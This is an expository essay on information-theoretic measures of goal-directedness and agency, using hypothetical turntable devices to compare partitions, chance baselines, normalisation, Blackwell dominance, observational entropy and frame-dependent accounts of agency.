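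The assumption that all previous states were equally likely makes no sense for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

Finally, Φ can be calculated only if the next state depends on the present state alone, and choosing a coarse grain can break this condition. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the analyst records only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it stays above depends on how far above it is, which the record doesn't show. The analyst also can't treat all the numbers above the threshold as equally likely, because there is no upper limit. Since the theory takes the maximum over all grains, one grain with an undefined value makes the overall Φ undefined.

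A supporter could exclude the troublesome grains, but would need an observer-independent reason to do so. Barrett and Mediano suggest looking at quantities related to Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the highest rate at which a system produces new information under any grain. This entropy is well defined for all ergodic systems, which are roughly those whose long-run averages don't depend on where they start. Maximising over grains can therefore work, provided someone first proves that the maximum exists.

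### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose counting only the information that a system needs to keep existing, which they call semantic information. They identify it by scrambling the system's information about its environment and checking whether the system becomes less able to keep existing.

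To begin the procedure, the analyst divides the world into a system and its environment, sets a time span, and specifies the probabilities of their initial states. The analyst also picks a viability function, which measures the extent to which the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system that could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead. They admit that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. A person and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't register one turning into the other.

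Next, the analyst breaks every correlation between the system and its environment, while keeping the probabilities of each one's own states, and lets both run to the end of the time span. The resulting fall in viability is the value of the information. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many have crumbled after a year. But birds that have hidden food will probably starve if someone moves them to a different forest, because they no longer know where food is. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

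Full scrambling shows how much the information matters overall, but not which part of it matters, so the analyst also tries partial scrambles. Each one uses a coarse-graining function φ, which merges some states of the environment into cells. The system keeps its information about which cell the environment is in and loses any finer detail. The analyst looks for the partial scramble that preserves the fewest bits while leaving viability unchanged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this the optimal intervention, and the bits it preserves are the semantic information.

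They demonstrate the procedure on a simulated agent in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It can eat anything within one step of itself, and it dies if it goes too long without eating. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to distinguish between those three. The optimal intervention merges them and keeps 1 and 5 separate. The three resulting groups have probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits, so about 60% of the agent's information is semantic.

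Under the entropy version of viability, none of Device D's 4 bits are semantic, because the turntable's existence doesn't depend on following commands. Scrambling changes which command goes with which stopping position, but the turntable still stops at each position equally often, so its entropy stays the same.

Now suppose the owner inspects each turntable after one run and scraps it if it stopped in the wrong half. Viability can then be the probability of passing the inspection, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert also allow viability to be defined as the probability of being in a chosen set of states. Merging all the commands in the same half makes Device D behave like Device B, which always passes, so one of Device D's 4 bits is semantic. If the owner scrapped turntables for any miss, all 4 bits would be semantic.

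This approach also separates Device D from Device C, which always stops opposite the command. If its information were fully scrambled, either device would survive half of the time. Without scrambling, Device D always survives and Device C never does, so the information raises Device D's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and lowers Device C's by 50. But both have 1 bit of semantic information, because the amount includes any bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms, so a tester would have to report the value as well as the amount.

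Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist supplies the viability function. They argue that this is less arbitrary than supplying a goal, because viability has to be defined for every physical system and almost any goal requires staying in existence. This argument is convincing for a bacterium but less so for a tool, whose survival depends on what its owner wants, so the measure again depends on the owner's purposes. The argument fails for systems that destroy themselves by succeeding. For example, a homing missile follows its target very closely, but the information it uses has negative value by this measure.

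The time span can matter as much as the viability function. A bird's memory of where it hid food may not affect its survival over an hour but may affect it greatly over a winter. Even when everything is specified, more than one intervention may be optimal. If a system knows about two equally good food sources and can reach only one, either piece of knowledge is enough, so the procedure can't determine which one matters.

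Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that analysts could also search for the system, time span and initial probabilities that give the most semantic information, and so detect agents automatically. They leave this search to future work. It would be another maximisation over descriptions, and would need a proof that the maximum exists and is unique.

### Variables that different observers would share

Two observers can make identical predictions while using different variables to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer can be sure that the other's explanation contains the same variable. Their motivation is communication between people, between AI systems, and between the two. A latent is a variable that an observer infers instead of seeing directly, such as the bias of a die. They call a latent "natural" over two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, if it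 meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Any reasonably large region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant region.

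Suppose Alice has a natural latent and Bob uses some other latent that satisfies mediation. Under the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

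The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make therefore requires X₁ and X₂ to each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

For a goal-tracking score, the two observed quantities can be the goal and the state. If an exact natural latent exists, its entropy equals the score, because the latent accounts for everything that the goal and the state share. The latent then also identifies what the bits are about:

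| Device | Natural latent between command and stopping position | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Device B | Which half the command was in | 1 bit |
| Device E | Which half the command was in, shown by an even or odd stop | 1 bit |
| Device D | The command | 4 bits |
| Device C | The command, shown by the opposite position | 4 bits |
| Device A | None | – |

The rule works well for Devices B and E. It selects halves for one and even/odd for the other, and each partition keeps the whole score with the fewest possible cells. It does not help with Device C, whose command and stopping position determine each other just as well as Device D's do.

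Device A has no exact natural latent. A stop at 6 can follow a command of 5 or 6, a stop at 7 can follow 6 or 7, and so on round the circle. Any variable that the command and the stop each determine on their own must therefore be the same for all 16 positions, and a constant can't account for the 3 bits that the command and the stop share. Approximate candidates aren't much better. The half of the circle that contains the command is nearly redundant, since the stopping position leaves only 0.125 bits of uncertainty about it, but it leaves more than 2 of the 3 shared bits unexplained. The command itself explains all 3 bits, but the stopping position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it.

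Natural latents are more useful when the errors are small, because the theorem allows small errors in both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

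The guarantee applies to latents that each observed quantity almost completely determines. A weaker, probabilistic kind of latent only requires X₁ to contain everything that X₂ could reveal about the latent, and vice versa. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a latent of the weaker kind always implies one of the stronger kind. The online post about *Natural Latents* later reported a fatal flaw in that proof, and a new proof appeared about a year afterwards.

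The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and the guarantee can fail if their predictions differ slightly. Bob's latent must explain the whole connection between the two quantities, which rules out limited observers such as the threshold reader of Device E.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same parts, and the division can change the result. Rosas and colleagues describe a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with an update rule that keeps the number of ones either always even or always odd. Whether the number is even or odd is a closed level of this system, but it isn't redundant across the cells, because anyone who can't see one of the cells knows nothing about it. But if X₁ is the whole row now and X₂ is the whole row later, each determines whether the number is even or odd. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell get a poor error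 bound when they treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate quantities, and expect a much better one from two batches of 500.

Even a perfect natural latent may not matter to anyone. Careful observers would agree on many variables, most of which have no bearing on whether a system did what someone wanted.

### Distinctions that change a decision

Learning which half of the circle the turntable stopped in gives 1 bit about its position, and so does learning whether the position is even or odd. Suppose a worker has to choose where to stand before a part arrives, and then walk round the circle to wherever it stops. With no information, the average walk is four positions, wherever the worker stands. Knowing the half cuts the average to two, but knowing only whether the position is even or odd leaves it at four, because the even and odd positions are both spread around the whole circle.

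But if the worker must prepare a red label for even positions and a blue one for odd positions, knowing whether the position is even or odd raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, while knowing which half it is in doesn't help. The value of a distinction is the best average result someone can get with it minus the best they can get without it. This value depends on the task, but the number of bits doesn't.

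This suggests partitioning the states by merging any two in which the same action is best. For someone who only needs a part on the correct side of a wall, this rule gives the two halves. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one reading is at least as useful as another for every decision only if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random errors. Neither the half nor even/odd can be worked out from the other, so the rule can't rank them in general.

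Halves should still be useful more often, because a turntable's rough position affects whether it blocks a doorway, where its shadow falls and how far someone has to reach, while few things depend on whether the position is even-numbered. But this is only a tendency, and the worker with the labels is an exception.

Considering decisions also changes how the devices compare, because an operator who knows how a device behaves can choose commands accordingly. When all 16 commands were equally likely, Device B beat Device A at stopping in the correct half. But an operator who only needs the first half can always command position 3. Device A then always stops at 3 or 4, both in the first half, so it does as well as Device B at this task and much better at reaching an exact position. An operator who knows how Device C behaves can command 13 to get 5, so Device C is as useful as Device D to that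 operator, but useless to one who doesn't know.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that measures based on an assigned goal describe what the information means to the scientist who assigned the goal, rather than to the system. This objection is serious for anyone studying a bacterium. It matters less for a turntable or an assistant that exists to carry out other people's goals, because the reason for testing such a system is to learn what happens to those people.

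The harder problem is deciding whose results to count and how much each one matters. For example, a faulty version of Device D goes to 0 when it should go to 15 and release a trapped hand. The release command comes up once in 150 factory runs, so if an injury costs £1 million, the fault costs an average of about £6,700 per run. The factory's owner and the person working at the machine may disagree about the £1 million figure, and they can't resolve that disagreement by measuring the turntable.

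## Checking and reporting a score

People often see a score without its description. They might read only that "this system tracks its goals at 3 bits", which could be true of very different turntables. Device A scores 3 bits with 16 equally likely commands. Device D, which never misses, scores 3 bits if the tester uses only eight commands or groups the stopping positions into pairs. Even a seized turntable scores 3 bits if the recorded state includes a display that narrows the command down to two positions.

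A reader should ask for the ensemble, the variables, the partition, the estimator and the number of runs, which are enough for someone else to repeat the test. For Device A, a full answer might be: "We drew each command at random from 16 equally likely ones, recorded only the stopping position, kept all 16 positions separate, and got a plug-in estimate of 3.0 bits from 200 runs."

Reporting standards for AI evaluations already ask for some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and for a short justification if the main figure is not a solve rate or a similar metric. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain a score's floor, ceiling and natural baselines.

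### Shuffling the goals

The natural baseline for a goal-tracking score is the score that chance alone would give. To estimate it, the tester repeatedly shuffles the commands among the runs, keeping the recorded stopping positions in order, and recalculates the score each time. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, explains that shuffling preserves how often each value occurs but destroys the dependence between the variables.

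The shuffled scores also provide a significance test. If K of T shuffles score at least as high as the real data, *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) estimates the p-value as (K + 1)/(T + 1). If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 0.001. A small p-value is evidence that the score isn't zero, but it doesn't mean the score is large.

The tester should do this for a range of partitions and report the whole curve. Here are the average plug-in estimates from 200 runs:

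| How the tester divides the stopping positions | Device A | Device B | Either device, commands shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 single positions | 3.01 bits | 1.42 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 8 pairs | 2.50 bits | 1.17 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 4 blocks of four | 1.75 bits | 1.05 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 2 halves | 0.88 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.06 bits |

Each row needs its own chance score. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations in the mouse*, a study of hearing, had the same problem, with estimates that rose with the number of response classes even for randomly generated responses. Device B's estimates fall from 1.42 to 1.00 bits as the chance score falls, which suggests that the extra 0.42 bits are estimation error. More runs would confirm this, since with 2,000 runs the highest estimate would average 1.04 bits.

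Subtracting the whole chance score can remove too much, because shuffled data spread over more cells. For Device B at single positions, it leaves 0.50 bits when the true score is 1 bit. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, compare two sample sizes to estimate how much of the chance score to subtract. For Device B, going from 100 to 200 runs lowers the average estimate from 1.80 to 1.42 bits and the chance score from 1.49 to 0.92 bits. The estimate falls about 66% as much as the chance score, so their method subtracts 66% of 0.92 bits. This leaves 0.82 bits, which is still too low but much closer to the true score.

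Plain subtraction does less harm when there are few cells. With halves, it lowers Device B's score only from 1.00 to 0.94. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, which sorted brain responses into four bins, reports only a slight underestimate when the true information is high.

Shuffling single runs also assumes that their order doesn't matter. Suppose an operator works through the commands from 0 to 15 during the day, while a disconnected turntable creeps forward as the room warms up. Commands and positions would rise together, and the score would be higher than nearly every shuffled score. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) handles such data by shuffling blocks of consecutive measurements, which preserves short-range patterns. Issuing the commands in random order avoids the problem.

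The tester should choose the partitions before seeing the results. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* warns against "parameter fishing" for a bin size that gives a significant result. For a fair comparison, a tester who searches for the best partition should run the same search on every shuffled data set and use the best score from each. The curve should also cover different sets of variables, since recording the load can raise a score from 3 bits to 4.

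### Bits and the fraction of H(G)

A score of 3 bits is 75% of H(G) when there are 16 equally likely commands, but only 25% when there are 4,096. A report should therefore give the score as a fraction of H(G) as well as in bits. It should also give the maximum score the partition allows, because even a perfect turntable scores only 1 of the 4 bits when the partition is into halves.

Many researchers divide by the average of the two variables' entropies instead, but this can change which system scores higher. Suppose one turntable overshoots by one position in a quarter of its runs. It scores 3.19 bits, or 80% of H(G). A second turntable has only eight positions, each serving two commands, and never misses. It scores 3 bits, or 75%. Dividing by the average of H(G) and H(S) still gives 80% for the first turntable but 86% for the second, because the second has fewer positions and therefore a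 lower H(S).

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, recommend dividing the score by the entropy of the correct answers alone, which here is H(G). They show that this is the only normalization that gives a perfect match a score of 1 and always preserves the original ranking. But it preserves the ranking only among systems tested with the same goals, so it doesn't make scores from different ensembles comparable.

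They also warn about an extreme case in which every item gets its own label. A tester would create this case by including the time of each run in the state. Every run would then have a unique state, and 200 runs of a broken turntable would score about 3.95 bits. Shuffling reveals the mistake, because the shuffled score is the same.

Explaining why bits are missing also helps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour from behaviours that an observer can't tell apart by their results. Device B is missing three bits for the first reason, because it treats all eight commands in a half alike. Device A is missing one bit for the second reason, because it responds differently to every command but neighbouring commands can produce the same stop.

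### Records of the goal and success rates

Shuffling doesn't reveal whether the state contains a record of the goal. If the state includes the command dial, the real score will be far above the shuffled one even when the turntable has seized. A better test is to disconnect the motor, send the usual commands and recalculate the score. Any variable that still scores above chance carries information from somewhere other than the turntable's movement, and the tester should remove it from the state.

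The report then needs a separate measure of whether the system met its goals:

| Device | Score | Stops at the commanded position | Stops in the commanded half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 50% | 94% |
| B | 1 bit | 12.5% | 100% |
| C | 4 bits | 0% | 0% |
| D | 4 bits | 100% | 100% |
| E | 1 bit | 6.25% | 50% |

A turntable that did not respond to its commands would have the same success rates as Device E, so Device E's score of 1 bit is not evidence of success by either standard. Device C does worse than chance on both.

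Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect success rates to information with a theorem that also covers overlapping goals. Let p be the rate at which the system satisfies the goal it was given, and q the rate at which its results would satisfy a goal picked at random. If all goals are equally likely, the score is at least

d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For Device A, stopping in the correct half gives p = 15/16 and q = 1/2, so the score must be at least 0.66 bits. For Device C, p is 0 but the formula still gives 1 bit, so the tester also has to check whether p is above or below q. To estimate p from ordinary logs, the tester needs to know which goal applied in each run and whether the system met it. To estimate q, the tester has to check each result against every possible goal, because q is the average share of possible goals that a result satisfies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues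 recommend using this measurement to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system based on the measurement corrupts the measurement.

### Comparisons that hold for every distribution of goals

Renaming the stopping positions never changes a comparison between two devices, as long as different positions keep different names. Changing how often each command occurs can reverse the comparison for some pairs of devices but not for others.

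Device X dominates Device Y if someone could reproduce Y's results by randomly processing X's. There must be a rule r that takes the position where X stopped and picks a new position, so that the new positions have the same probabilities as Y's:

p_Y(t|g) = Σ r(t|s) p_X(s|g), for every command g

The sum runs over X's stopping positions s. The rule depends only on s, not on the command. For example, Device D dominates Device A because someone could toss a coin to decide whether to advance D's stopping position by one.

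The dominating device scores at least as high for every distribution of goals, by the data-processing inequality. Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that the dominating device also allows results at least as good in every decision problem, and that its advantage carries over to several independent runs. He proved the converse, that a device at least as good in every decision problem must dominate, only for cases with two possibilities. The general result is now named after him, and Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues set it out for information channels in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017).

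Neither Device A nor Device B dominates the other. Device A can stop at 8 after a command of either 7 or 8. To imitate Device B, a rule applied to Device A's results would have to turn that 8 into a position in the first half in one case and in the second half in the other, which it can't do because its input is 8 in both cases. Conversely, Device B treats commands 0 and 4 identically, so no rule applied to its results could reproduce the difference in how Device A treats them.

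The devices' ranking by score also depends on which commands are used. If the commands are 7 and 8, each given equally often, Device A scores 0.5 bits and Device B scores 1 bit. If they are 0 and 4, again given equally often, Device A scores 1 bit and Device B scores 0. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which discusses medical classification, argues that in such cases it is correct to conclude that there is no ranking independent of context.

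*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that Blackwell's order also doesn't measure how much more informative one source is than another. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) develops one remedy, which is to find the largest number of bits by which one channel can fall short of another under any distribution of inputs. Device A never scores more than 0.5 bits below Device B, while Device B can score up to 2.16 bits below Device A. Someone who will read exact positions but knows nothing about future commands therefore risks a smaller shortfall by choosing Device A.

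### The limits of dominance

Dominance assumes that the reader can see the exact results and process them in any way. This assumption matters when comparing Devices B and E, which dominate each other. A rule can turn B's results into E's by picking a random even position when B stops in the first half and a random odd position when it stops in the second. A similar rule turns E's results back into B's. The two devices therefore have equal scores at full resolution for every distribution of goals, but a tester who records only which half the device stops in gets 1 bit from Device B and 0 from Device E.

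Even Device D can lose its lead over Device A. Suppose the commands are 0 and 1, equally often, and the tester records only whether the turntable stopped at one of those two positions or somewhere else. Device D always stops at 0 or 1, so it scores 0 bits. Device A sometimes overshoots to 2, but only after a command of 1, so it scores 0.31 bits. Device D is guaranteed to keep its lead only if the tester reads Device D's exact position. The lead then holds however coarsely the tester reads Device A.

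Merging goals can also hide a difference between signals. In a three-goal example from Rauh and colleagues, two signals look equally informative when two of the goals are merged. With the goals kept separate, one signal carries 0.66 bits and the other 0.31. But in one decision problem, the signal with 0.31 bits gives the better average result, 1/2 compared with 3/8, because much of the other signal's information is about a goal for which the decision makes no difference.

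Having more information for every distribution of goals isn't enough for dominance either. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) formally defines this weaker relation, in which one channel is "more capable" than another. Suppose a machine has two possible commands, left and right. One version obeys 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way. Another obeys 60% of the time and otherwise jams visibly in the middle. The version that jams carries at least as much information however often each command occurs. When the commands are equally likely, it scores 0.60 bits and the first version scores 0.53. But someone guessing the command from the result would then be right 90% of the time with the first version and only 80% with the one that jams.

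### Two analysts and the same runs

Suppose Maya and Tom receive the logs of 200 runs of Device A and 200 of Device B, with each command drawn uniformly at random from the 16 possible commands. Maya uses the exact stopping positions, gets 3.01 bits for Device A and 1.42 for Device B, and reports that A tracks its goals better. Tom uses only which half of the turntable each run stopped in, gets 0.88 bits for Device A and 1.00 for Device B, and reports that B tracks better.

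An auditor first compares their descriptions. Both used the same runs, commands and estimator, and both measured only where the turntable stopped, so they differ only in the partition. With the motors disconnected, both devices score at chance, which rules out a record of the command as the source of the scores. The auditor then shuffles the commands 999 times for each of the four scores. No shuffled score reaches any of the real scores, so both devices respond to their commands under both readings.

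Next, the auditor checks whether estimation error could explain the disagreement. Maya's figure for Device B is probably too high, since chance alone gives 0.92 bits at that resolution, but correcting it would widen Device A's lead. Tom's gap is just 0.12 bits, but it is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of his figure for Device A is about 0.02 bits and his figure for Device B hardly varies.

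Maya can reproduce Tom's figures exactly by grouping her positions into halves, but Tom can't recover hers because he discarded the exact positions. Once they share her data, they agree on every number. Maya can say that, with equally likely commands, Device A's exact position carries about 3 of the 4 bits in the command and Device B's carries much less. Tom can say that the half in which Device B stops carries the full bit available, and that the half in which Device A stops carries slightly less. Neither can say that one device tracks its goals better without naming the partition. For claims about success they need the hit rates, which are also higher for Device A with exact positions and for Device B with halves.

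The choice of device depends on what a miss costs. Suppose each position between the command and the stop costs £1, and stopping in the wrong half costs an extra W. Device A is off by half a position on average and stops in the wrong half in one run out of 16, so its average cost is £0.50 + W/16. Device B is off by 2.625 positions on average but never stops in the wrong half, so its average cost is about £2.63. Device A is cheaper on average only if W is less than £34.

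They should also find out which commands the machine will receive in use. Device A ends up in the wrong half only after a command of 7 or 15. If the owner never needs those two positions and uses the other 14 equally often, both devices score 1 bit when scored by halves, and Device A is cheaper whatever W is.

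## Whether the score belongs to the system or to the description

Maya and Tom could rank the two devices only under a particular partition. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Others think that a proper measure shouldn't depend on the observer's choices. Physicists have had much the same argument about entropy.

### Entropy and the experimenter's variables

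In thermodynamics, entropy limits how much useful work a system can provide. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, denied that a physical object has an entropy of its own. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. One experimenter might control its temperature and pressure, and another its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. The entropy each one finds depends on the variables in that experiment, so it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the variables.

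Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, showed that the choice of variables has physical consequences. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, and nobody can tell them apart until the discovery of Whifnium, an imaginary element that lets A2 through but blocks A1. A container holds half a mole of A1 on one side of a wall and half a mole of A2 on the other. Someone removes the wall and the gases mix. Before the discovery, physicists say the mixing leaves entropy unchanged, and they correctly predict every experiment they can do. After the discovery, they say entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin, even if every atom follows the same path as before.

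The second group can use the difference to extract work. If they put in a Whifnium piston, A2 passes through it while A1 pushes against it, which yields about 860 joules at 300 kelvin. A piston made of a second imaginary element, which blocks only A2, yields another 860. An observer who thinks all argon is alike sees heat turn entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics.

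Goal-tracking scores also have consequences that anyone can check. Suppose Maya and Tom each have to store the 200 commands that Device A received, which take 4 bits each, or 800 bits in total. Each can consult their own records of where the device stopped. Maya recorded exact positions, which leave 1 bit of uncertainty about each command, so she needs only about 200 bits. Tom recorded only which half the device stopped in, so he needs about 625. These figures depend on what each of them recorded, but not on anyone's opinion.

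Jaynes didn't think every choice was equally good. In 1965 he criticised physicists who tried to prove the second law by dividing the possible microscopic states into cells, because the change they found came from their own "artificial" division and had no physical significance. He wanted variables that experimenters can measure or control, linked by reproducible relations such as the one between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature.

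Thermodynamics also has a warning sign for missing variables. Jaynes advised anyone who sees an apparent violation of the second law to look for a variable they have missed. Goal-tracking scores have no such sign. If a tester reads only whether Device A stopped at an even or odd position, the score is 0 bits, and the tester can't tell from that result that a better reading would give 3 bits.

### Observational entropy

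Physicists now have a general formula for the entropy of a system under a chosen partition, called observational entropy. If pₓ is the probability that the state is in cell x, and Vₓ is the number of exact states in that cell, then

S_obs = −Σ pₓ log₂(pₓ/Vₓ)

Observational entropy equals the entropy of the cells plus the average logarithm of their sizes. Suppose Device D has received a command of 5. Its observational entropy is 0 bits for someone who reads exact positions and 3 bits for someone who reads only halves, because the half contains eight positions. A coarser reading can raise observational entropy and lower a goal-tracking score, but it never does the reverse.

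The score is the average fall in observational entropy when the observer learns the command. With halves and 16 equally likely commands, Device D's observational entropy falls from 4 bits to 3 bits when the observer learns the command, so the score is 1 bit.

The score is the difference between two entropies, H(S) and H(S|G), and taking the difference removes some of the dependence on the description. Visser (2018) points out in his workshop slides, *Observer dependent entropy*, that anyone can make ordinary entropy as large as they like by splitting the cells, since dividing each cell into M equally likely parts adds log M. Suppose a tester divides each of the turntable's positions into four, and Device A lands in one of the four at random. H(S) and H(S|G) both rise by 2 bits, so the score stays at 3 bits.

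Visser regards the original thermodynamic entropy, defined by heat and temperature, as in some sense "objectively real", unlike the entropy of a chosen partition. The argon example suggests the contrast is less sharp, because how much heat someone can turn into work depends on which pistons they have.

*Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (Rubino, Brukner and Manzano, 2026) studies an observer whose instruments can't distinguish closely spaced energy levels. A process that looks irreversible with precise instruments may look reversible to this observer, or the other way round, and the work it appears to yield can change too. But the laws connecting these quantities still hold, with the same inequality for the second law and the same theorems about random fluctuations in work at every precision.

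The precision of the instrument doesn't fully determine the partition. Rubino and colleagues give the example of energy levels spaced 0.1 apart and an instrument that resolves differences of 0.15. The instrument can't distinguish level 1 from level 2, or level 2 from level 3, but can distinguish level 1 from level 3. Grouping levels that are too close to distinguish therefore doesn't divide them into separate cells. The researchers had to choose a starting point and mark off intervals from it, and they chose the lowest level for convenience.

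Goal-tracking scores also obey the chain rule and the data-processing inequality under every description, but these are theorems about probability that apply equally to dice and the weather. Obeying them is therefore no evidence that a score describes something about a turntable. Rubino and colleagues' laws have more physical content because they rest on assumptions about heat and quantum dynamics.

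Even if the laws hold for every partition, some partitions may be more meaningful than others. Kobashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems*, argues that observational entropy should be interpreted thermodynamically only when the partition corresponds to thermodynamic observables. He uses three such partitions. The first is based on a small system together with the energy of its surroundings, the second on the energy in each region, and the third on the total energy. They suit different questions. If one end of an isolated metal bar is hot, an observer who tracks the energy in each region sees the heat spread out, but one who tracks only the total energy sees no change.

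A similar restriction makes sense for goals. The score for even and odd positions is correct for any turntable, but it is a useful measure of goal-tracking only if someone's goal depends on whether the position is even or odd.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments:

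- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. When a person feels their way with a stick, an observer could count the stick as part of the person or part of the environment.
- A reference, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy comes from elsewhere. In formal causal models, different choices of variables can give different verdicts.
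- A principle for deciding whether the system meaningfully pursues a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that temperature as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- A choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A program that gives a different response to each input is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't if only a change in the rule itself counts.

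The same commitments arise for the turntable. For instance, if the boundary includes the operator who picks the commands, the goal comes from inside the system and is no longer an input.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work. Their examples make a good case that agency requires these choices. But to support this, they sometimes claim only that two plausible frames can disagree about certain systems, which doesn't show that frames disagree about every system. For example, the position of a seized turntable scores 0 bits for every set of commands and every partition.

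They also call the commitments "arbitrary", but their examples don't show that they are. They suggest that observers could choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour, and they call for research comparing such principles. If one of those principles is defensible, the choice isn't arbitrary.

### A measure based on internal mechanisms

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so it could no longer serve as an objective feature. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the related objection that the results of modelling agents from outside may vary with how much agency the observer assumes.

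Kagan and colleagues propose looking at how a system processes information internally. They define three classes:

- Class I systems have no memory. They may amplify an input or add noise to it, but don't otherwise transform it.
- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to their past outputs.

They propose Class III as a necessary condition for agency, though not a sufficient one. Their definition can be written as

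output now = T(input now)

next T = G(present T, output now)

where T is the rule for turning inputs into outputs and G is the rule for changing T.

This measure also depends on how the system is described. Kagan and colleagues' example of Class II is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The input is a voltage and the output is a current, so T divides the voltage by the present resistance. The current then changes the resistance, which changes the next T. That fits the equations for Class III, but they put the memristor in Class II because they count its changing resistance as part of its state, and the formula for updating that state stays the same.

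Their Class III example, a memristor with added variables that slowly adjust the strength and baseline of its input, can move the other way. These variables also follow fixed equations, so an analyst who counts them as part of the state would put the device in Class II. More generally, if G never changes, an analyst can always treat T as part of the state and describe the whole system with one fixed rule.

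The classification of thermostats shows the same dependence. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats under Class I, but put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II as feedback systems. The thermostat in their simulation turns on and off by a timer, regardless of its input. Testing for adaptation requires further choices, such as window length. They measured how strongly each device responded in 4-second windows, and note that a longer window could average away real changes while a shorter one could give noisy results.

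Their comparison still has value. When they drove both simulated memristors with the same repeating voltage, the ideal one retraced the same loop on a graph of current against voltage, while the adaptive one's loop kept shifting. That difference is real, and the researchers could detect it because they had fixed their variables and method.

### How specific a goal is

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. For example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal chance, and moves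 towards it 80% of the time. It scores 0.28 bits, and a mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 1 bit. Here, the measure equals the mutual information between the side with the cheese and the direction the mouse takes. As with Device C, a mouse that always moved away would also score 1 bit.

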